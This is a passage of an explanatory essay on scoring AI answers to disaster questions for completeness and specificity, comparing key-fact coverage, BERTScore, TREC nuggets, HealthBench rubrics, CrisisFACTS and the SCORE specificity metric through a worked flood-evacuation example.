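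A judge can therefore help with omitted details only if its instructions name the details to look for, as an expert-written rubric does, or if it can reliably identify which details the reader needs.

### Whether stronger judges will need a list

Stronger models may come to meet the second condition without help. Advice on emergency warnings is widely published, so a capable judge could recognise that an evacuation answer needs a zone and a deadline. When Fox and colleagues let the GPT judge reason at length, its score on missing facts rose from 0.570 to 0.670. When they also gave it the list of facts, the score reached 0.699, still below the 0.786 from separate checks without reasoning. The judge's score on added or altered facts also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

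*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain when reasoning is enough. The study compared how well models judge whether an item belongs in a set with how well they list the whole set. A judge that has to work out the required details by itself faces a task close to listing. The models were much better at judging single items. When the models reviewed answer keys, they also caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Where a short rule defined the set, reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008. Where the model had to work out a computer program's requirements from a prose description, reasoning did not help GPT-5.1, though it narrowed Claude Opus's gap from 0.274 to 0.096.

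Evacuation orders resemble the first case, because the standard list of warning contents is short. I expect strong judges to penalise answer B soon, if the best ones don't already. The shopkeeper with the 2.5-metre barrier is more like the second case, because a judge can't infer a barrier that nobody has mentioned.

A developer can test a particular judge by deleting one detail at a time from good answers and checking whether the score falls. For answer C, the developer would remove the zone, the deadline and the height in turn, and score the intact answer several times to see how much the score varies by chance.

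## Completeness: counting the required facts an answer states

Key-fact coverage measures completeness as the share of required facts that an answer states. An answer states a fact if a reader could learn that fact from it, whatever the wording, so "6 pm" counts as "18:00". The Ashford question has three required facts: Zone B must leave, the deadline is 18:00, and the water will reach 3 metres.

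| Answer | Zone | Deadline | Height | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong hour) | Yes | No | Yes | 2/3 |
| B (no details) | No | No | No | 0 |
| C (right, in other words) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| D (Marlow's details) | No | No | No | 0 |

Coverage is the first score to rank C alone at the top, which gives it an AUC of 1 on this example. It orders the other three less well. B and D tie at 0, although D misinforms the reader and B only leaves her uninformed. A scores well above B, although B might get the woman in Zone B out of the house sooner. Coverage also doesn't account for claims outside the list of required facts, so C would still have scored 3/3 if it had added an invented road closure.

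### Disaster questions with listed facts

DisastQA, the disaster-management test by Chen and colleagues, uses coverage as its main score for open questions. Its 1,000 open questions are divided equally among eight kinds of disaster, including floods, disease outbreaks and armed conflict. A language model turned a search query into each full question, using a relevant passage. Specialists then corrected the question and wrote or rewrote the reference answer. For 200 of the questions, 25 per kind of disaster, they also split the reference answer into required facts, with an average of 4.4 per answer. A second person checked each list, and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

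Twenty models then answered the questions under three conditions. In one they had no passage, in another they had only the right passage, and in the third they had the right passage shuffled among four distractors, which ranged from closely related to irrelevant. In this mixed condition, a model had to pick one passage, name it and answer from it. Human annotators read each answer and marked each required fact as present or absent. The averages below are calculated from the published scores of the 20 models:

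| Evidence | Coverage | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 74.3% | 0.873 |
| Right passage and four distractors | 84.5% | 0.898 |
| Right passage only | 91.5% | 0.904 |

Every model scored higher on both coverage and BERTScore with the right passage than with none, so BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of an answer and its reference, can register a large improvement. It was less reliable when the evidence went from mixed to clean. Coverage rose for all 20 models, but BERTScore fell for five. Gemini 1.5 Pro's coverage rose from 84.0% to 95.1% while its BERTScore fell from 0.906 to 0.897. A developer who had cleaned up that model's search results and looked only at BERTScore would have concluded that the change made the answers worse.

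### Two rankings of the same models

The scores disagree more when the task is to choose between models. These are five of the 20, with mixed evidence:

| Model | BERTScore F1 | Rank | Coverage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.913 | 1 | 91.5% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.910 | 2 | 89.8% | 3 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.907 | 3 | 69.7% | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.886 | 18 | 93.5% | 1 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.870 | 20 | 85.7% | 7 |

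GPT-5.2 stated more of the required facts than any other model but had the third-lowest BERTScore. Gemma-7B stated the fewest and had the third-highest BERTScore. Each model has the same rank on ROUGE-L as on BERTScore.

Across all 20 models, the rank correlation calculated from Chen and colleagues' table (Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau) is −0.08 for mixed evidence, 0.02 for no passage and 0.24 for the right passage alone. With 20 models, the correlation has to reach about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so none of the three is clearly different from zero. Leaving out the two extreme models, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-7B, raises the mixed-evidence correlation only to 0.16, so that result doesn't depend entirely on them.

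The most serious reason to be careful with these figures is that some overall coverage scores conflict with Chen and colleagues' breakdown by the number of facts a question requires. With mixed evidence, Gemma-7B scores between 77.1% and 86.4% at every level, so no average of those scores can equal its reported overall score of 69.7%. Weighting the levels by their shares of the 1,000 questions gives about 84%. Similarly, Hunyuan-7B scores 72.6% overall but at least 80.4% at every level. Recalculating all 20 overall scores this way puts Gemma-7B 17th instead of last, leaves GPT-5.2 first, and gives a correlation with BERTScore of 0.20. The agreement remains weak, but the contrast between Gemma-7B's two scores is probably smaller than the main table suggests.

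The two scores also come from different questions, as the team calculated BERTScore on all 1,000 and coverage only on the 200 with lists. With mixed evidence, 15 of the 20 models have coverage between 82.0% and 87.1%. The 200 lists contain about 880 facts, so chance alone could easily move a model's coverage by two points, enough to reorder much of the middle of the ranking.

Answer length could also explain GPT-5.2's results. A long answer has more chances to include a required fact, and its extra words lower its similarity to a short reference. To account for this, Chen and colleagues set a word limit for each question, about 50 words for the easiest and 150 for hard ones. This should reduce the effect of length, though a model that uses the full limit still has an advantage over one that stops early. The prompt also told the model how difficult the question was, as defined by the number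 of required facts, which is a hint real users don't supply.

The model scores date from early 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The finding about the metrics should last longer, because BERTScore averages over words no matter which model wrote the answer.

### What the lists contain

Coverage counts only the details that the list's author wrote down. Some of the required facts in DisastQA are precise, such as the percentages of electronic waste that come from different products, but others are vague. One question asks about recent research on fires on suspension bridges, and one of its five required facts is that the researchers "provided recommendations for engineering practice". An answer can state this fact without telling an engineer what any of the recommendations are.

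Matching can also be too lenient. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a wildfire burned 48,000 acres, forced 15,000 residents to evacuate and made the air hazardous for three days. The model answered that the fire "forced large-scale evacuations in nearby communities". Chen and colleagues counted this as one of the three facts, although it leaves out the number of evacuees, which someone arranging shelters would need. By the same standard, answer B could get credit for the zone because it says that residents must leave. To prevent this, the list's author can make the detail the required fact ("15,000 people evacuated" or "the zone is B") and tell annotators to give no credit without it.

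Coverage exposed omissions even in the best models. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 occasionally conveyed the general story but left out quantities such as casualty figures. They found this pattern by reading the failures, because an overall coverage of 93.5% doesn't reveal it.

### Giving facts different weights

Plain coverage gives the deadline and the height of the water equal weight. Several tests instead separate the facts an answer must contain from those that are merely useful.

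The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-standing series of shared tests for search systems. TREC's organisers call a required fact a "nugget". *FreshStack* (2025), a test of search over technical documents, defines a nugget as a core concept or atomic fact essential to a response. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes TREC's latest nugget-based test. Each system received 105 requests of two or three sentences and answered each in at most 400 words. The organisers labelled each fact "vital" or "okay", and the main score was the share of vital facts that the answer fully stated, with no credit for partly stated ones.

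NIST's assessors applied this score by hand to 20 sets of answers to 22 of the requests. The best set scored 0.39. Its answers covered 70% of the requests' subtopics, counting a subtopic as covered if the answer fully stated at least one of its facts. A system can therefore address most of what a user asked about and still omit most of the facts that assessors consider vital. The requests were broad (one asked about the effects of sport on society, including pay, inclusion, business and equipment), so a short question about an evacuation should be easier to answer completely.

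Jafari and colleagues replace the two labels with a scale. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The program converts each rating to a number from 0 to 1 and combines them:

> importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4
>
> weighted recall = importance of the stated facts / importance of all listed facts

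The constants α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Suppose both are 1, the zone and the deadline get 5 on each scale, and the height gets 5 for relevance and 3 for salience. The weights are then 2, 2 and 1.5, and Answer A scores 3.5/5.5, or 0.64, slightly below its unweighted 0.67. For A to drop below one half, the deadline would have to weigh more than the other two facts combined. A weight based on the information's value to a particular reader could be that large, but one based on a general rating of salience is unlikely to be.

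Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts, first with all facts weighted equally:

| Prompts | Precision, lowest to highest model | Recall, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| LongFact (questions on 38 topics) | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm (varied writing tasks) | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

They conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. The LongForm results fit this well, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The precision figures for biographies are also suspiciously low. Zhao and colleagues found a precision of 94.5% for GPT-4o's 100-word biographies, and although the models differ, a gap that large suggests that the retrieved documents lacked many true facts. The lists of required facts came from the same documents, so the recall figures may be unreliable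 too. When Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts by importance, models were better at stating the top few than the whole list, which is somewhat reassuring for short questions with a few obvious requirements.

### Points for harmful statements

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses weighted lists of criteria to score answers in medical conversations. Physicians write the criteria for each conversation, and a language model checks whether the answer meets each one. A criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Helpful content earns points, and misinformation or harmful advice loses them. The score is the answer's total points divided by the sum of all the positive points available, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

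Negative points can separate an omitted detail from a wrong one. Suppose a rubric for the Ashford question gives 10 points for the zone, 10 for the deadline and 5 for the height, and deducts 10 for a wrong zone and 10 for a wrong deadline. C gets 25/25, or 1. A gets (10 + 5 − 10)/25, or 0.2. B gets 0 and D gets −20/25, or −0.8, so they no longer tie. A developer who thinks a wrong deadline is worse than no details at all can cut the rewards to 5, 5 and 2 and keep the penalties at 10. A then gets −3/12, or −0.25, which is below B.

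The average also depends on how the program handles negative scores. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises any negative answer score to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which states that it follows the official procedure, lets a single conversation score below 0 and restricts only the average to between 0 and 1. A system that gave answer C to one resident and answer D to another would average 0.5 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second. Under the first rule, D lowers the system's average no more than B would, which removes much of the reason for having negative points.

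### Daily summaries of disasters

The large test closest to emergency work is CrisisFACTS, a TREC task in which systems summarise each day of a disaster from news and social media posts. Vitiugin and Castillo (2022) note in *Cross-Lingual Query-Based Summarization of Crisis-Related Social Media* that summaries made by copying sentences from the sources often leave out who, where and when.

Buntain, Horne and colleagues, in *CrisisFACTS 2023*, describe the second and last round, with 11 teams. They pooled the facts from all the summaries, merged near-duplicates, and had six NIST assessors label them for use in an official incident report:

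| Label | Meaning | Score | Times applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Clearly helps to fill in the report | 1 | 9,927 |
| Poor | Possibly useful, but confusing, badly formed or lacking a critical detail | 0 | 4,447 |
| Redundant | Already in the same day's summary | 0.5 | 3,207 |
| Lagged | Already in an earlier day's summary | 0 | 3,025 |

Under these rules, a statement that mentions road closures without naming the roads could earn no credit. This is stricter than giving credit for "large-scale evacuations", and it suits readers who have to act. Similarly, information labeled "lagged" earns no credit because it is out of date.

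A system's recall was the total score of the facts it stated, divided by the number of facts with a score above zero. The best system got 0.175. Seeberger and Riedhammer (2024), in *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting*, report 0.160 for their own entry and an average of 0.078 for the participants.

These scores are low partly because of how the evaluation was designed. The organisers took at most 32 facts per day from each system, but the assessors applied the "useful" label 507 times to a single day of one event (several assessors worked on that event, so some labels concern the same fact). A redundant fact also adds only half a point to the numerator but a full point to the denominator, so even a summary that stated every fact could score below 1. Buntain and colleagues suspect that the merging step also lowered the scores. It treated two facts as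 duplicates only if their BERTScore was at least 0.91, which may have been too strict and left each system with its own version of the same fact.

That threshold may be too loose to catch altered details. In the earlier worked example, answer A had a BERTScore of about 0.987 against the reference. A program with a threshold of 0.91 would probably merge "by 18:00" with "by 20:00", show the assessors only one version, and give both systems that version's label.

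CrisisFACTS also provides evidence for similarity scores. Across 18 systems, Kendall's tau between the assessors' ranking and the BERTScore ranking was 0.59 when the reference summary came from the assessors' useful facts, and 0.62 when it came from Wikipedia. This is far better than the agreement in DisastQA. The systems in CrisisFACTS differed much more, with recall ranging from 0.024 to 0.175, and almost any reasonable score can separate very good systems from very bad ones. Using BERTScore to match facts may also have brought the two rankings closer. Seeberger and Riedhammer add that the BERTScore model accepts only 512 tokens, much less than a full event summary, so it scored only part of each one. A developer could reasonably use BERTScore to discard the weakest of a varied group of systems, but not to choose among the best few.

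### Requiring every critical fact

An average score doesn't show which fact is missing. Answer A scores 2/3 because it lacks the deadline. An answer that lacked only the height of the water would score the same, even though it would meet the needs of the woman in Zone B. A simple alternative is to pass an answer only if it states every critical fact. Under this rule, C passes and the other three fail.

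The rule gives much lower figures than the average does. Suppose a question has four critical facts and a system states each of them 95% of the time. Its average coverage is 95%. If the omissions are independent, the share of answers with all four facts is:

> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

So 19% of residents would get an answer missing at least one critical fact. If omissions aren't independent, the share of complete answers could be anywhere from 80%, if no answer ever lacks more than one fact, to 95%, if every answer states either all four facts or none. Coverage is the same in both cases, even though one resident in five misses a single fact in the first and one in twenty misses all four in the second. In DisastQA, GPT-5.2's coverage was 93.5%, with 4.4 facts per question. If its omissions were independent, about 74% of its answers would be complete.

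This rule only makes sense for a short list. A few DisastQA reference answers contain ten or more facts, and one contains 14. A system that states each fact 95% of the time would state all 14 only 49% of the time, and most of its failures would probably come from omitting facts that no reader needed. The rule is also sensitive to marking errors. If the checker wrongly marks 2% of stated facts as absent, a system that states all four required facts every time would pass only 92% of the time.

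A developer can use the all-facts rule to decide whether a system is good enough to release, and the average to see whether a system that fails is improving. A separate pass rate for each kind of fact is more useful for repairs. If a system gives the zone 99% of the time and the deadline 80% of the time, the separate rates show that the deadline is the problem, but the average of about 90% hides it.

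### Who writes the list

All these scores assume that the list is right. Specialists wrote the lists for DisastQA and physicians wrote those for HealthBench, but this is slow, so language models now do much of the work. In the TREC test, four models extracted facts from relevant documents and GPT-4.1 merged the results. NIST's assessors then edited the lists, splitting complicated facts and changing which ones were vital. Upadhyay and colleagues scored the same answers with and without this human work:

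| Author of the list | Who matched facts to answers | Kun-Third | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Language model | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Language models, edited by people | Language model | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Language models, edited by people | People | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The column headings are the names of three entries. Using the same list of facts, the language model gave all 20 hand-scored entries more credit than people did. Kun-Third ranked first of the 20 when people did the matching, second when a model did it, and fifth when models had also written the list. Upadhyay and colleagues found that rankings agreed best with the fully human ones when people edited the list and a model did only the matching. A team with limited expert time should probably spend it on the list first and the matching second. It should probably also use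 automatic scores only for ranking, because their absolute values are likely to be too high.

A list can also lack a fact because of how the list was compiled. In CrisisFACTS, the list contained only facts that at least one system had returned. If every system had missed a bridge closure, the closure would not have been on the list, and no system would have lost credit for omitting it. Lists that a model extracts from retrieved documents have a similar weakness, because if the search misses the evacuation order, its deadline won't be on the list either.

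Human checking doesn't remove every error either. One reference answer in DisastQA gives the main sources of electronic waste in Indian cities as large household appliances (42%), communications equipment (34%) and consumer electronics (14%). The source passage calls the last figure "the remaining 14%", but the three add up to only 90%, so at least one figure is wrong or a category is missing. The specialists copied the numbers faithfully, so a system that corrected a figure would lose credit.

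In an emergency, a list of required facts can become wrong within hours. Suppose that at 15:00 the authorities in Ashford bring the deadline forward from 18:00 to 17:00. A system that reads the new order and answers "17:00" now scores 2/3 against the old list, while one that repeats the old order scores 3/3, even though its deadline is an hour too late. For recorded test questions, a developer can easily avoid this by fixing the date and the documents along with the list. For live questions, nobody can write the correct values in advance, but a developer can still list the kinds of detail that an evacuation answer needs (a zone, a deadline and a water level) and check the values the system gives against the order in force.

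## Specificity: whether details are stated and supported

A developer who lists the kinds of detail an answer needs must also decide what counts as stating each one. "Zone B", "Ashford" and "the county" are all locations, but only "Zone B" lets the woman who lives there know that the order covers her.

### Levels of detail

One claim is more specific than another if it entails the other but the other does not entail it. "The order covers Zone B" entails "the order covers part of Ashford". The reverse does not hold, because the part could be Zone C. Specificity therefore comes in levels:

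| Detail | Fine | Coarser | Coarsest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Zone B | Part of Ashford | Part of the county |
| Deadline | 18:00 today | This evening | Today |
| Water level | 3 metres | More than 2.5 metres | More than 1 metre |

How specific a claim needs to be depends on the decision. A claim is specific enough if the same action is best for every value it leaves open. For the shopkeeper whose barrier holds back 2.5 metres, "more than 2.5 metres" is as useful as "3 metres", but "more than 1 metre" doesn't settle whether to move the stock. Someone planning to leave at 19:00 needs a more precise time than "this evening", while "today" is enough for someone already loading the car.

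Entailment can't rank every pair of claims by specificity. "Zone B must leave today" is narrower about the place and "part of Ashford must leave by 18:00" is narrower about the time, so neither entails the other. Any single specificity score for a whole answer therefore depends on how place and time are weighted. A specific claim can also be false, since an answer that wrongly names Zone D is as specific as one that correctly names Zone B.

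*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) includes a prompt that instead defines specificity as the number of specific expressions divided by the total number of words. Specific expressions are names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates, and times or durations. Answer A to the Ashford question has three in 15 words ("Zone B", "20:00" and "today") and scores 0.20, as does answer D. Answer C has two in 14 words and scores 0.14. The height of the water is not counted, because lengths are not on the list. This measure is easy to automate and can describe a style of writing, but it scores an answer with the wrong hour the same as one with the right hour.

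### Credit for a coarser answer

Tests of short factual answers usually accept only the finest level. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, give the example of a question about where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. If the reference answer is "Barbican Centre", then "London" gets no credit, just like "Paris". Their alternative, GRANOLA QA, lists the correct answers from finest to coarsest (Barbican Centre, London, UK) and calculates two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any level. Informativeness depends on the level i of the finest match:

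> informativeness = exp(−λ × (i − 1)), or 0 if nothing matches

The constant λ sets how quickly the credit shrinks. If λ is 0.7, the three levels earn 1, 0.50 and 0.25. With the levels in the table above, a deadline of "today" would get 0.25 and answer A's "20:00" would get 0, which is the right order for the woman in Zone B. These steps don't suit the shopkeeper, for whom the second level of detail about the water is as useful as the first and the third is useless. A developer who knows the decision could set the credit for each level by hand.

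A language model, PaLM 2-L, wrote the coarser answers for 12,452 questions, using short descriptions from the database Wikidata. Yona and colleagues checked 124 questions by hand and found that every answer was correct. However, 9% of the examples had levels of detail out of order, and 6% had an answer too trivial to count, such as "a music label" when the question asked which label represents a singer.

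They then had PaLM 2-L answer the questions from memory, and scored its answers with BLEURT, a similarity metric, against the finest reference answer:

| PaLM 2-L's answer | Share of questions | Average BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the finest level | 49.5% | 0.83 |
| Correct only at a coarser level | 5.6% | 0.28 |
| Wrong | 44.9% | 0.26 |

BLEURT barely distinguished correct but imprecise answers from wrong ones. The small share in the middle row suggests that the model usually gave a precise answer whether or not it could give a correct one. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, it gave three different dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958.

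### Place names in disaster reports

Levels are harder to define for places that don't fit inside one another. Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, trained language models to find what a disaster had damaged and where. One post about an earthquake reports damage to the embankment of the Jatlaan canal. It also mentions the Mangla dam, where the canal begins, and Punjab, which the canal irrigates, but reports no damage to either. Across all 1,461 posts, the annotators marked 1,831 of 2,649 place mentions as affected by the disaster. A checker that accepted every place mentioned as an affected location would be wrong about three times in ten.

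Suppose a model returns "Jatlaan" where the annotators marked "Jatlaan canal". A strict comparison counts this as an error, just as it would "Punjab", while a loose one counts it as correct. Jatlaan is also a town, and damage to the canal doesn't mean the town was damaged, so "Jatlaan" may not be just a less specific version of the right answer. A repair crew that went to the town might still have to search for the breach. Hameed and colleagues' best model had an F1 score of 0.74 for affected places, but that score doesn't show how many of the errors were partly correct names rather than entirely wrong places.

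Comparing areas on a map avoids some of these problems with names. *ROUGE* (Hasbini, Severino and colleagues, 2026) describes a database unrelated to the word-matching score of the same name. A language model, instructed to give the most precise location in the text, extracted 14,138 disaster impacts from 716 Red Cross reports. To check its locations against those extracted by people, the team divided the area that two locations share by the area they cover together.

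If Ashford has ten zones of equal size, "Ashford" scores 0.1 against "Zone B" by this method, and "Zone D" scores 0. "Zones B and C" and "the northern half of Zone B" both score 0.5. A developer would want to penalise the narrower answer more, because it leaves half of Zone B in the path of the flood, while the wider one only sends people in Zone C on a needless journey.

The database also shows that one passage can support different levels of detail for different facts. From a report on floods in Sudan, it records 64 deaths across the country in August 2024, without a specific day. From the same paragraph, it records displaced people in Northern State and Red Sea State. An answer that placed the 64 deaths in Red Sea State would be more specific than the report supports.

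### How SCORE checks an answer

SCORE, by Shomee and colleagues, applies this kind of check to long answers about natural hazards. The team generated 1,412 questions from templates. Each question is about one of seven hazards (cold waves, heat waves, coastal flooding, ice storms, hurricanes, droughts and wildfires) in a US county prone to it. The imaginary user asking it has one of 40 professions in transport, water, energy, buildings or communications, such as bridge inspector or substation engineer.

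Random combinations produce a wide range of questions with little effort, but some make little sense. In one, a wastewater treatment specialist asks about the "cascading impacts" of an ice storm between coastal protection and building systems in Richland, South Carolina, which is well inland. Like many test questions, it also isn't tied to a decision.

To score an answer, a language model splits it into claims and lists every hazard, location, timeline and intensity they mention. Three judging agents, all language models, then compare each claim with the five research abstracts that the system retrieved. Each agent labels all four kinds of detail:

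| Label | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The claim states the detail and the abstracts support it | 1 |
| No | The claim states the detail but the abstracts contradict it or don't confirm it | 0 |
| N/A | The claim doesn't mention the detail | Left out |

The majority label wins, although three agents with three labels can also split three ways, which a majority rule doesn't resolve. The program then averages the values for each kind of detail and combines the averages:

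> average for a kind of detail = yes labels / (yes labels + no labels)
>
> specificity = sum of (weight × average) / sum of weights

The weights are 0.6 for the hazard, 0.2 for the location, and 0.1 each for the timeline and the intensity. Both sums exclude any kind of detail that the answer doesn't mention.

### Specificity and relevance disagree

Shomee and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer all the questions from the same abstracts. Besides specificity, they measured relevance in two ways.

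Masked relevance is a variant of the Ragas method, which generates questions that an answer would fit. An answer can score well on that method just by repeating the question's keywords. To prevent this, masked relevance first uses a language model to replace the hazard, profession, concern and type of infrastructure with placeholders, so "electrical grid" becomes "infrastructure". The rest of the calculation is the same, with five generated questions.

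Their other measure scores the whole answer against the question with a reranker, a model that search engines use to sort results by how well they match a query. The specificity scores below come from Wizwand's benchmark listing, *RAG Question Answering on SCORE domain-specific hazard response dataset (test)* (2026).

| Score | Judge | GPT-4o's answers | Gemini 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (out of 100) | GPT-4o | 61 | 55 |
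| Specificity (out of 100) | Qwen3-8B | 58 | 45 |
| Masked relevance (out of 1) | GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Masked relevance (out of 1) | Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Reranker relevance (no fixed scale) | BGE reranker | 6.69 | 7.08 |

GPT-4o's answers scored higher for specificity with both judges. GPT-4o favouring its own answers is unlikely to explain this, because the gap was wider with Qwen as the judge (13 points) than with GPT-4o (6 points). Gemini's answers scored higher on the reranker, and on masked relevance with Qwen as the judge. A developer choosing by relevance would therefore have picked Gemini, while one choosing by specificity would have picked GPT-4o. This disagreement matters more than which model was better, because both models are now old.

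Gemini's lead in relevance is less well supported than GPT-4o's lead in specificity. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two models nearly tied on masked relevance. The reranker's scale has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell whether 0.39 is a large difference. Masking may also lower the scores of detailed answers, because the placeholders carry over into the generated questions while the real question keeps its original terms. An answer with many technical terms would then lose more than a general one.

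Shomee and colleagues also used the reranker to measure how much each point contributes to an answer's score. They removed the points one at a time and ordered them by how much the score dropped, largest drop first. This changed the order in 1,393 of GPT-4o's 1,412 answers and 1,397 of Gemini's, which they interpret as a sign that the reranker weighs the points meaningfully. But shuffling five points at random would change their order 119 times out of 120, so the high rate is not evidence that the new order is better.

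### Details the formula never misses

The Ashford answers reveal a flaw in the specificity formula. The last column below gives what each answer would score if a missing detail counted as 0 instead of dropping out:

| Answer | Hazard | Location | Timeline | Intensity | SCORE's formula | Missing details count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.9/1.0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | N/A | N/A | N/A | 0.6/0.6 = 1.0 | 0.6 |
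| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0/1.0 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0/1.0 = 1.0 | 1.0 |

Answer D gets four yes labels if the judges overlook which town passage 2 describes. Answer B names only the hazard yet gets full marks for specificity. A judge might accept "dangerous levels" as an intensity, because Shomee and colleagues' instructions to human annotators give "increasing" and "extreme cold" as examples. B would then score 0.7/0.7, which is still 1.0, or 0.7 if missing details were counted.

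Shomee and colleagues average over only the claims that mention a detail, to avoid penalising details that few claims mention, such as intensity. An answer with twelve claims shouldn't have to repeat the deadline in all of them, but this approach makes less sense when none of them gives a deadline. A developer can keep this average but enter 0 for a required detail that no claim mentions.

As published, the score is closer to a weighted version of faithfulness than to a measure of how much detail an answer gives. As with faithfulness, a system can raise its score by leaving out a doubtful detail. Answer A would go from 0.9 to 1.0 without its deadline. If the score also counted missing details, answer A would get 0.9 with or without the deadline. The score would need negative points, as in HealthBench, to rank a wrong deadline below a missing one.

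Padding an answer can raise this score too. If answer A made four more claims that correctly included "today", its timeline average would be 4/5 and its overall score would rise from 0.9 to 0.98, even though the deadline would still be wrong.

Shomee and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o gives more detailed answers than Gemini, but its higher score shows only that the abstracts supported a larger share of its details. Gemini could have scored lower by giving more details and getting more of them wrong.

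A separate test gives better evidence for their conclusion. The team changed the hazard or the location in each question and compared the new answer with the old one. Gemini's answers changed less, as one would expect if they were more general. When the team only reworded the questions, both models' answers stayed much the same, with average similarities of 0.86 to 0.89. This test would be less reliable for short warnings. If the question changed from Ashford to Marlow, a system could correctly go from the reference answer to answer D by changing only three words. The embeddings of the two answers would be very similar, so a precise system would look generic.

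Shomee and colleagues have published their questions, answers and specificity results for download, so anyone can recalculate the scores with missing details counted as 0 and check whether GPT-4o still scores highest.

### Whose weights?

Even with missing details counted, answer B gets 0.6 for mentioning water. Shomee and colleagues gave the hazard and location the most weight because they consider these the most important for tying a claim to a real risk. An answer about the wrong hazard is useless, but the question already names the hazard, so nearly any answer on the subject will include it. Over half of the score then depends on something the user typed.

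The effect on the Ashford answers is large. In this table, missing details count as 0, and the weights are in the order hazard, location, timeline, intensity:

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Equal (0.25 each) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| The woman in Zone B (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The last row assumes that she knows a flood is coming and only has to decide whether and when to leave. The shopkeeper would need a high weight on intensity, and an engineer planning for the next 30 years might accept SCORE's weights. The weights should therefore be set for each question, along with the list of required details. The score would then be close to key-fact coverage, except that the list would contain kinds of detail rather than correct values.

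Hasbini and colleagues gave the hazard little weight when they matched their model's entries to those that people had extracted. For entries with a number, the hazard has a weight of 2 out of 46, while the type of impact has 12 and the location on the map has 5. They were pairing database entries rather than grading advice, and entries from one report mostly share a hazard, so it does little to tell them apart. The hazard also does little to distinguish between answers when the question already names it.

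### Support from five abstracts

Shomee and colleagues state that a yes label means the abstracts support a detail, not that the detail is true, so SCORE has the same limit as faithfulness.

The judges are also instructed to accept a location if it is in the same state as the one in the abstracts, so a study of one county can support a claim about another several hundred miles away. This leniency is sensible for planning advice drawn from research papers, because few abstracts describe the user's own county. It would defeat the purpose of the check for an evacuation order, because Ashford and Marlow could easily be in the same state.

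The system's writing prompt also conflicts with how SCORE marks answers. The prompt tells the model to include the user's location and time span in its recommendations, but the judges never treat the user's profile as evidence. If the model repeats a time span from the profile that no abstract mentions, the judges should label it "no". GPT-4o and Gemini may therefore have lost some points for following instructions, although the published averages don't show how many.

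Another of Shomee and colleagues' scores, context utilisation, measures how much an answer depends on the retrieved text. The program removes one retrieved claim at a time and calculates how much a language model's confidence in the same answer falls. Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Removing a claim lowered confidence by 1.3% to 1.7% on average, and by almost 10% at most.

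As with similarity scores, averaging over the whole answer hides the effect on a single detail. Suppose removing one claim from the retrieved text lowers the probability of the correct hour from 0.9 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. In a 100-token answer, confidence drops by only 2.2%, so the claim that supplied the deadline would look little more useful than the average claim. The necessary probabilities aren't available for GPT-4o and Gemini, so the team calculated them with small open models. The score shows which claims a small model would have needed to produce the answer, and these may not be the ones GPT-4o used.

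### How often people agree

Ten annotators checked 50 of the answers, two to each answer. They used the same three labels as the judging agents but gave each answer one label per kind of detail, instead of labelling each claim. The chance column below, calculated from the published kappas, shows how often two people would agree if they assigned labels at random in the proportions the annotators used.

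| Detail | Annotators agree | By chance | Kappa | Annotators and GPT-4o agree | Annotators and Qwen agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 76% | 0.67 | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 56% | 0.68 | 77% | 73% |
| Intensity | 78% | 59% | 0.46 | 75% | 59% |
| Timeline | 52% | 35% | 0.26 | 45% | 40% |

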